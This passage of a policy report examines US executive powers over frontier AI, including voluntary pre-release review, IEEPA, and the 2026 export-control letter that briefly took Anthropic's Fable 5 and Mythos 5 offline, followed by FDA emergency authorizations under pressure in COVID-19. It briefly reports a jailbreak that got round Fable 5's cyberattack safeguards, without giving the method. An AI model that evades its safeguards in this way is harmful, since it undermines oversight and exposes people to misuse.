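Ordinary customers could wait considerably longer than the 30 days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public release usually comes after the trusted partners have had the model for a while.

### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

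Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Congressional Research Service therefore describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

Skeptics doubt that developers can refuse the review in practice. TechTarget suggests that companies working with federal agencies or bidding for their contracts may fear losing business if they refuse. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may also have to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic three months before the order gives some support to the fear of losing business.

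Still, "licensing" overstates what Executive Order 14409 does. A developer can skip the review without breaking the law, and the government cannot use the order to block a release after the 30 days. The skeptics are describing something closer to pressure from a large customer.

However, the disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It states only that section 3 creates no licensing power. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing authority, so the government could still make a demand under the DPA or restrict a model through export controls.

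Informal pressure can also be harder to challenge than the loss of a license, which a company can usually ask a court to review. If a company delays a model for fear of losing contracts, it has no decision to appeal, and the order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

The government has made it difficult to find out what developers are agreeing to. An administration official said the voluntary framework was finished by August 1, but its text was not public. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026) and was in court over the requests by September 1 (Protect Democracy, 2026). If the text sets consequences for refusing, or lets officials extend the review, the case for calling the framework licensing is much stronger.

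### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with AI risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that he called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

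Executive Order 14409 lets government officials see certain models before release. The accord relies on the companies' own controls and on auditors, who could examine how a developer makes decisions as well as what its models can do. But an auditor without legal powers cannot stop a training run, and a company could ignore the auditor's advice without breaking any law.

A company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit might violate the ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC enforces that ban and could bring a case against the company, but the president could now dismiss the commissioners for doing so.

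## IEEPA and export controls

Ten days after the voluntary order of June 2, 2026, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers against an AI developer. It told Anthropic that foreigners needed a license to use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department relied on export-control law, which, unlike the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), does not require the president to declare a national emergency. The two laws are easy to confuse because both restrict dealings with foreigners, and for many years IEEPA was the only legal basis for the export regulations.

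### What IEEPA lets a president do

Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad, IEEPA lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit various dealings in property, including its use, transfer, importation and exportation. In the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and 11 kinds of dealing, which make 99 possible actions. For example, the president can block a transfer to freeze a bank account, or prohibit exportation to create an embargo.

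The property must be property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", a phrase courts have read broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois because its money was meant to benefit foreigners. A president could similarly argue that IEEPA applies to an American AI developer with foreign investors or customers.

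The order would still have to deal with the foreign threat the president had declared. An order to stop foreign spies from obtaining a model would easily meet that requirement, but an order to halt a training run because an American company might lose control of its own model would not, unless the president could show that the danger came largely from abroad.

IEEPA's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. Someone who willfully violates an IEEPA order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

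### Informational materials and the TikTok rulings

IEEPA does not let a president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as books, films and news feeds. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and extended it in 1994 to information in any format. Another exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

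In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, because he believed China could use the app to collect Americans' personal data. The Commerce Department then told American companies to remove TikTok from their app stores in late September and, from November 12, to stop hosting it or carrying its traffic.

Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to begin. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos. Nichols answered that the ban was meant to keep Americans from sharing videos, photographs and messages on TikTok, so it regulated informational materials at least indirectly. In *Marland v. Trump*, decided on October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the November restrictions at the request of three people who earned money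 from their TikTok videos.

These were preliminary rulings about what IEEPA allows, and neither judge rejected the emergency. No appeals court settled the issue, because President Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021. In 2024 Congress did what the president had been unable to do under IEEPA, passing a statute that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

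It is unclear whether IEEPA's exemption for information covers an AI model's answers. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally protect only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot writes each answer on request. A developer could argue that IEEPA itself protects information in any format and does not require it to exist beforehand. The exemption also excludes some exports that the government controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons, so it might not protect a model that can write software for cyberattacks.

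### Learning Resources v. Trump

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to "regulate" in IEEPA does not authorize any tariffs. In 2025, Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued.

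The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. IEEPA does not contain the words "tariffs" or "duties", although Congress uses such words when it delegates tariff powers. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. None of the other powers IEEPA grants in the same list raises revenue.

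All six justices in the majority joined that reasoning. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that required clear authorization from Congress under the major questions doctrine. There, Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also objected that, on the government's reading, a president could gain unlimited tariff power through an emergency declaration that no court could review and that Congress could end only with a veto-proof majority. Because only three justices supported this part, it does not bind lower courts, though they may find it persuasive.

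Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary methods of reading a statute led to the same result. She pointed out that Congress had tightly restricted the president's other tariff powers through measures such as maximum rates, time limits and public hearings. If IEEPA allowed tariffs, any president could escape those restrictions by identifying a foreign threat. Jackson also relied on the committee reports on IEEPA, which describe a power to control or freeze foreign property.

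Brett Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that Congress knew this when it passed IEEPA in 1977. Two years earlier, an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's tariffs under an older statute with the same wording. He also found the majority's result odd, because it let a president block every import from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

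Congress often grants a severe power without a milder one that raises money, odd as that is. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can suspend trading in a company's shares but cannot tax the trades. The Nixon precedent is a better argument for the dissent, though the majority was reluctant to assume that Congress had adopted one specialized court's reading of an older law.

Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling might not restrict presidents much, because other statutes authorize tariffs. Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs on the day of the decision and announced a 10 percent worldwide tariff under the Trade Act of 1974, according to Paul, Weiss. But that statute allows at most 15 percent for 150 days, so he could continue to impose tariffs only within limits set by Congress.

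### What the ruling means for other emergency powers

The holding in *Learning Resources* is fairly narrow. It separates regulation from taxation, and Roberts expressly declined to define everything else that "regulate" covers. He treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA. A president could therefore still use the act to stop an American developer from selling its models to foreign customers, unless the informational materials exemption applied.

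The justices' votes also give a president a reason to describe an AI danger as foreign. Kavanaugh's dissent objected to using the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, but not to using it in emergencies generally. In 2023, he, Thomas and Alito joined Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in applying the doctrine to the emergency law Biden had relied on to cancel student loans. So six current justices have applied it to a domestic emergency statute, but only three applied it to IEEPA.

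Six justices, in Kagan's opinion and the major questions part of Roberts's, worried that a president could use IEEPA to escape the limits in other statutes. They would probably be skeptical if a president claimed that a general power to "regulate" let him approve a training run that the model board had lawfully halted. The board would be in a weaker position if it had approved a model and the president wanted to keep it from foreigners, because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in IEEPA's grant of power.

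### Cloud computing and the power grid

Presidents also use IEEPA for narrower rules on technology. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the DPA for reports from American developers, but it relied on IEEPA when it told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud-computing companies to report any foreigner who rented their machines to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Biden did not need to declare a new emergency, because President Obama had declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024 but never completed them.

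The 2026 emergency over bulk-power equipment, meaning the transformers and other machinery of the high-voltage grid, also rests on IEEPA. Trump's May 2020 order on the same subject shows how this can bypass a regulator. It let the energy secretary ban equipment linked to a foreign adversary if he judged it a serious security risk. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission kept its existing power to approve the security standards that utilities had to apply to their suppliers, but the secretary could now decide separately which equipment a utility was allowed to install. This substitution was fairly defensible because the executive has intelligence about foreign suppliers that the commission mostly lacks.

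### How an emergency law ran the export system

The longest use of IEEPA in place of ordinary law concerned *dual-use* exports, which are civilian products with military applications. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department control them, but the act was set to expire and Congress often could not agree to renew it.

When the Export Administration Act lapsed in August 1994, after several shorter lapses, President Clinton declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered officials to keep applying the export regulations. Congress revived the act for nine months from November 2000. It expired again in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared another emergency. He described the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology in light of the act's expiry, so the emergency existed partly because Congress had not passed a bill.

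Presidents renewed Bush's declaration every year while Commerce kept deciding license applications, updating its lists of controlled products and punishing violators. Most exporters probably noticed little difference. But IEEPA was an imperfect substitute, with low fines until Congress raised them in 2007. Commerce's enforcement agents also lost their statutory power to make arrests, so the U.S. Marshals Service had to deputize them.

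Congress finally passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), in August 2018. By then IEEPA had supported the regulations for all but nine months of the previous 24 years. (Presidents continued to renew the emergency even after 2018, because a few older sanctions provisions still depended on it.)

The arrangement was less alarming than its length suggests, because presidents were preserving a system that Congress had designed, and Congress did not object. But it shows that presidents can use an emergency law to run an ordinary licensing system for decades. If Congress gave the model board's statute an expiry date and then failed to renew it in time, a president might use IEEPA to keep the board's rules on foreign access in force and have the Commerce Department administer them.

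### The letter of June 12, 2026

ECRA gave Commerce a permanent basis for the *is-informed letter*, a private notice telling one company that a specified export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before writing a public rule. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it had received one covering its best AI chips, and Commerce published broader restrictions that October. Commerce can send these letters without an emergency declaration or public explanation.

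On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and that Anthropic offered it to far fewer customers.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about both models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter, says Anthropic needed a license to export the models to any country or transfer them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

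The letter also covered *deemed exports*. Under export-control law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Canadian programmer in Chicago would therefore have needed a license to use Fable 5, as would Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not ordered, because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company disabled both models worldwide that evening and left its less capable models running.

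### What each side said

The government did not publish the letter or the evidence behind it. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report on iTnews, Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulations require but not the facts supporting it.

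In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It called the directive a misunderstanding and said such a narrow problem should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

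Anthropic also said it had tested the safeguards with the government for weeks before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Administration officials blamed Anthropic for the export controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who said that the company's response to the reported vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

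Under Secretary Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later denied that a call from Jassy was the reason. He told members of Congress that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. When they asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, handled such assessments.

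Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers suspected the directive was meant as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year. Others thought the company had invited the restrictions by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

The public evidence does not settle which side was right about the danger. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the flaw minor, though it did describe the flaw. The government may have had classified information, but it showed none and asked the public to accept its judgment.

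### Was the letter lawful?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mayer Brown analysis republished by Mondaq, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an export might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Neither provision is part of IEEPA, and there are no reports that Lutnick relied on a national emergency, so the directive was almost certainly an export-control action rather than an IEEPA order.

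| | IEEPA order | Is-informed letter |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency | The president must declare one | Not required |
| Who acts | The president, or an agency the president authorizes | Commerce Department |
| Publicity | Declaration and orders appear in the Federal Register | Private letter to one company |
| What it can restrict | Dealings in property with a foreign interest | Exports and transfers of items under Commerce's control |

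The directive still stretched export-control law. Fable 5 customers send requests to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but never obtain a copy of the model. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export unless the underlying technology or code is transferred. Mondaq adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS does not have it yet.

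Export-control law also defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not identify any item for which the models were needed. Commerce had earlier written controls for model weights but had never applied them to a model offered only as an online service.

The military-intelligence regulation was also a poor match. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it concerns users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the directive covered foreigners of every nationality. The government could answer that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian agent can pretend to be Canadian. That might justify strict identity checks, but it does not explain why Commerce needed to restrict Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could identify.

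The essay suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for widely distributed software. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had distributed access to Fable 5, not the software itself.

In a letter, Representative Sam Liccardo and other lawmakers questioned whether Commerce had followed ECRA's interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If it had not, they asked what allowed it to skip that process.

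An Anthropic customer brought the first lawsuit. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, and its complaint also cited IEEPA. ECRA carries over IEEPA's exemptions, including the one for informational materials, so Legion could invoke them against an export control even if Commerce had not used IEEPA.

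Unlike the TikTok users, Legion could not win by showing that Commerce had acted unreasonably, because ECRA excludes most export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion had to show that the department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. The remote-access argument was well suited to that test because it concerned the limits of Commerce's authority, not the danger of the models.

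Even if the model board had tested Fable 5 and licensed its release, Commerce could have sent the same letter under a separate statute, without suspending the board's rules or consulting it. The license would have remained valid, but Anthropic could not have used it to serve foreign customers, and in practice the company might have had to stop serving Americans as well.

### How access returned

Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees without a license, and he also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released its newest model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had previewed the model's capabilities to officials, and there are no reports that it received an is-informed letter.

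On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. A judge in Legion's case no longer had a directive to set aside, so the courts may not decide whether remote access to a model is an export until Commerce sends another such letter.

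Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* says Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to its models. The tighter safeguards may mean officials had found a real weakness, or only that Anthropic was willing to make changes to get its product back. The executive order of June 2 had made early access voluntary, but by the end of the month Anthropic had offered more of it while the government was blocking its best models.

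## FDA emergency authorizations under political pressure in COVID-19

Officials can pressure a regulator without formally overruling it by attaching consequences to a refusal, much as they did with Anthropic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the White House and the health department pressed the FDA over a malaria drug, a blood product and vaccines. The FDA signed every decision itself, so these are cases of pressure rather than suspension or substitution. A fourth case, on diagnostic tests, shows that an emergency declaration can also make a regulator stricter.

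The fullest account of the first three comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which also investigated the meatpacking plants. Democrats led the panel (PBS NewsHour, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*, 2022), and its August 2022 report is openly hostile to Trump's officials. But the panel relied on the officials' own emails and text messages, and interviewed Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner at the time.

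### How an emergency authorization works

Under most circumstances, a company may sell a new medicine only after the FDA has approved it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* (2018) explains. For approval, the company must supply "substantial evidence" that the medicine works, which normally means well-controlled clinical trials. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides a faster route, the emergency use authorization (EUA). It has three steps:

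1. The health secretary determines that there is a public health emergency, or a significant potential for one, that affects national security or Americans living abroad. (The defense and homeland security secretaries can make similar determinations about attacks.)
2. The health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations.
3. The FDA decides whether a particular product qualifies.

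In the third step, the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires officials to conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective", and that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than ordinary approval does, according to FDA guidance quoted by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021).

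| | Ordinary drug approval | Emergency use authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Not needed | The health secretary must declare that circumstances justify authorizations |
| Evidence that the product works | Substantial evidence, normally from well-controlled trials | Reasonable to believe that it "may be effective" |
| Other treatments | May already exist | No adequate, approved and available alternative |
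| When permission ends | No fixed date | When the secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization |

The president has no formal role in this process. Health Secretary Alex Azar made his determination on February 4, 2020, more than five weeks before President Trump declared a national emergency under the NEA. When Congress and President Biden ended that national emergency in 2023, the authorizations stayed in force.

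The lower standard is sensible in an epidemic, because patients may die while a trial is still enrolling. It also leaves a lot to judgment, which gives officials who want a particular answer room to argue for it. A laboratory experiment and a few encouraging case reports might be enough for "may be effective". A court would rarely second-guess these decisions, because they are "committed to agency discretion" under section 564.

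### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. In early 2020, laboratory experiments suggested it could stop the new coronavirus from multiplying in cells, and several television hosts took up the idea. On March 19, with Hahn standing beside him, Trump said the drug "could be a game changer". Two days later he cited a French study and urged the drug's use "IMMEDIATELY". The study enrolled 36 patients, and the researchers did not assign the treatment at random.

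Azar declared on March 27 that circumstances justified emergency authorizations for drugs. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine the next day. The agency's chief scientist wrote in the authorization letter, *Request for Emergency Use Authorization For Use of Chloroquine Phosphate or Hydroxychloroquine* (2020), that several countries recommended the drugs based on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". The authorization was fairly narrow, covering only drugs from the national stockpile and only hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial.

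Rick Bright signed the request as head of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's office for developing emergency treatments. He later said in a whistleblower complaint that his superiors had wanted to make the drugs available much more widely and that he had sought the narrow authorization as a compromise. The department replied that Bright himself had asked for the authorization, which is compatible with his account.

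The FDA also had a practical reason to act, because doctors were already giving the drugs to COVID-19 patients and lupus patients were having trouble getting them. The Select Subcommittee reports that hydroxychloroquine prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000 percent in March, and the authorization came only a few days before the month ended. Still, the authorization probably made the treatment look more respectable. In one group of 1,376 New York hospital patients in March and April, 59 percent received the drug, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*.

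On April 24 the FDA warned that hydroxychloroquine could cause dangerous heart rhythms. Its reviewers also rechecked the laboratory studies and found that, at the doses the FDA had suggested, too little free drug would reach the lungs to affect the virus, and that a dose large enough to do so would be toxic. In a trial of 150 hospital patients, those who took the drug cleared the virus no faster than those who did not.

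The decisive result came from RECOVERY, a British trial coordinated by Oxford University. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group had died, compared with 25.0 percent of the usual-care group. The difference could be due to chance, since the result is statistically compatible with anything from a 3 percent cut in the death rate to a 23 percent increase. The trial makes a substantial benefit very unlikely, though it does not prove that the drug killed anyone.

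The investigators announced the preliminary result on June 5. Ten days later, BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the authorization, and the agency did so the same day. The FDA (2020) concluded in its revocation letter and memorandum that it was no longer reasonable to believe the drugs might be effective against COVID-19. Hahn told the House panel that the doctors on the White House task force agreed with the decision.

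### The campaign to bring the drug back

Others in the White House disagreed. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, kept telling Hahn that the drug worked and met the legal standard. Hahn later said that some of these conversations amounted to inappropriate pressure. Steven Hatfill, a doctor who volunteered full-time for Navarro, drafted a new request for authorization and gave it to the Henry Ford Health System, a hospital group in Detroit, to submit as its own. He told his contact there never to mention the White House together with his name.

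On July 6, Henry Ford asked the FDA to authorize the drug for preventing COVID-19 and for treating it early. The next day, Trump praised a Henry Ford study that other scientists had criticized as seriously flawed. The request was still pending when the government's treatment-guidelines panel met on August 5. After the meeting, Hatfill proposed that the attorney general investigate the panel and that Navarro then ask Hahn to restore the authorization. Hatfill thought Hahn was "weak and will fold". But the FDA refused the request around August 10 and never reauthorized the drug.

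Officials in the health department also looked for a way to promote hydroxychloroquine without the FDA's authorization. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, and hydroxychloroquine was still approved for malaria. In late July, while the Henry Ford request was pending, Azar's general counsel circulated a document emphasizing that doctors could prescribe it for COVID-19. One adviser wanted to delete the word "serious" from the document's warning about adverse events. Promoting the drug this way would have reduced the effect of the FDA's revocation without overruling it.

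Navarro and Hatfill defended themselves in a manuscript of more than 50 pages, arguing that hydroxychloroquine had to be given early, outside hospital, and that the FDA and other officials had caused deaths by blocking it. RECOVERY did not test this directly, because all its patients were already in hospital. A later British trial studied people at home. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* found no evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or deaths, but regulators had stopped that part of the trial early, so it had too few patients to be conclusive. Navarro and Hatfill were entitled to ask for better outpatient trials, but the evidence they had did not justify another authorization.

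### Convalescent plasma

People who recover from an infection carry antibodies in their plasma, the liquid part of the blood, and doctors have given this plasma to other patients for more than a century. In April 2020 the FDA and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, set up a program that eventually provided it to more than 100,000 COVID-19 patients. The program had no comparison group without plasma, so it could not show whether the treatment worked. The FDA had wanted randomized trials too, but Hahn said the agency struggled to persuade universities to run them.

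The FDA was nevertheless ready to authorize plasma by about the second week of August. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other officials objected that the evidence was too weak, and the FDA agreed to gather more. Collins later told Hahn that Trump had expressed dismay about NIH "roadblocks". According to press reports, Trump complained to Collins, "you doctors are killing me!" He wanted the authorization by Friday, August 21, before the Republican National Convention opened the following Monday.

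The FDA did not reach a decision that Friday. On Saturday, Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying treatments and vaccines until after the election. Hahn called him that afternoon and said the agency was close to a decision or had made one. That evening Peter Marks, the career scientist in charge of vaccines and blood products, sent Hahn a new analysis and expected officials to sign the authorization by morning. The FDA issued it on Sunday, August 23, and the White House scheduled a press conference for that day.

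Hahn told reporters that, if the data held up, of "100 people who are sick with COVID-19, 35 would have been saved". This was badly wrong, because Marks's figure was a 35 percent *relative* improvement in survival. If 10 of every 100 patients in the comparison group died, a 35 percent reduction in deaths would bring that to between six and seven, saving three or four people in every 100.

Even the correct figure was weak evidence. It applied only to patients under 80 who were not on ventilators and had received plasma within three days of diagnosis, and it covered only the first seven days. Patients given plasma rich in antibodies did better than those given plasma with fewer, but the analysis could not show whether they did better than they would have without plasma.

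Trump and Azar misused the number as well. Trump said plasma had been "proven to reduce mortality by 35 percent". Outside scientists protested immediately, and on August 24 Hahn apologized on Twitter and explained that the figure was a relative reduction. He had not cleared the apology through the administration's normal channels. Paul Alexander, an adviser in the health department, insisted that Hahn had "no correction to make" because 35 percent was the correct relative figure, but this did not address how Hahn had described it. Alexander had a stake in the matter, since emails described in *Trump HHS advisor pressured FDA, says House subcommittee* (Mezher, 2021) show an official in the department pushing for both the hydroxychloroquine and plasma authorizations.

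Azar declined to accept responsibility when the House panel questioned him in October. The health department told the FDA to end its contract with the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologize. Hahn reassigned Emily Miller, a political appointee who had helped write his talking points. The FDA had hired her days earlier at the White House's insistence.

The RECOVERY trial eventually tested plasma properly. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2021), in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, reported on 11,558 patients, half of whom received plasma rich in antibodies. In both groups, 24 percent died within 28 days. Plasma also did not help patients with no detectable antibodies of their own, who might have seemed most likely to benefit.

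The authorization may still have been lawful despite that result, because in August 2020 it was arguably reasonable to believe that plasma "may be effective". FDA officials had favored plasma before Trump intervened, and the record does not show that he forced the agency to authorize something its staff rejected. His pressure probably affected the timing, and the rush to a press conference certainly made the evidence sound better than it was.

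### The two-month rule for vaccines

The FDA's most important choice about vaccines was how long companies should watch trial volunteers for side effects before asking for authorization. In the summer of 2020 it settled on a median of two months after the last dose, so at least half the volunteers would have been observed for that long. Hahn said the staff chose this period after reviewing when harmful effects of vaccines usually appear. They informally told the manufacturers about it while the companies were still setting up their large final-stage trials.

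In September the FDA sent formal guidance containing the rule to the health department and the White House for approval. By then it was clear that no company could meet the rule before the presidential election on November 3. Trump had been promising a vaccine "maybe before a special date".

Azar and his aides questioned the scientific basis for seeking two months of data. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, objected too, and officials asked Hahn to consider changes. He refused, partly because "any changes would be obviously reported and would further reduce vaccine confidence". On September 23, Trump told reporters that the guidance sounded like "a political move" and that the White House might not approve it.

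Hahn also recounts the administration's better argument. Trump had told him he wanted vaccines approved quickly "to save lives", and authorizing an effective vaccine without a two-month wait could have saved many people. But millions of healthy people were going to take these vaccines, so a rare side effect could harm many of them. A rushed authorization could also have discouraged people from getting vaccinated. Marks pointed out to Hahn that the World Health Organization was proposing even longer monitoring.

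On September 29, with the guidance still blocked, Marks warned that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would. The FDA had to prepare briefing papers for an already scheduled October meeting of its vaccine advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. Marks's staff added an appendix summarizing what the agency had told vaccine makers, including the two-month rule in the same words as the blocked guidance.

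The FDA published the papers on October 6. Hahn told the White House they were coming but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows called him to say the formal guidance had been approved. Blocking it would have achieved very little because the rule was already public. Trump called the rule "another political hit job" on Twitter.

### The call of December 11

Pfizer applied for authorization on November 20. On December 1, a Fox News reporter told Hahn that the White House was describing a "vigorous discussion" with him about the pace of the review. Meadows told Hahn the story was "totally made up". When Britain authorized the vaccine the next day, Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to his office.

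The advisory committee met on December 10, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorize the vaccine. Early the next morning, Trump publicly told Hahn to get the vaccines out "NOW". Press reports then said that Meadows had ordered Hahn to resign if the FDA did not issue the authorization by the end of the day. Hahn called those reports untrue at the time, but in a later interview he told the Select Subcommittee that Meadows had made a "truncated statement" that might have concerned Hahn's job, and had hung up when Hahn asked what it meant.

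The FDA issued the authorization that evening. Whatever Meadows meant, he was arguing only about a few hours' difference in timing, because Pfizer had submitted the two months of data, the outside experts had discussed them in public, and the FDA had already made its decision.

### How a declaration slowed down testing

Problems with diagnostic tests began in February 2020 and did not involve a White House pressure campaign. Hospital and university laboratories often design tests for their own patients. The FDA claimed the power to review these tests as medical devices but for decades had mostly chosen not to use it, so a laboratory could usually introduce a new test without asking the agency for permission.

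On February 4, Azar's declaration made emergency authorizations available for coronavirus tests. It was intended to speed things up, but under FDA policy it also meant that a laboratory now needed an authorization before using its own test. Laboratories had to collect validation data and prepare applications, and some struggled to obtain samples of the virus.

This would have mattered less if the government's own test had worked. The FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on February 4, but many state laboratories found that one component of the kit gave unreliable results. Few of them could test anyone for much of the month, while the virus spread. On February 29 the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use tests they had validated themselves, if they applied for authorization within 15 business days.

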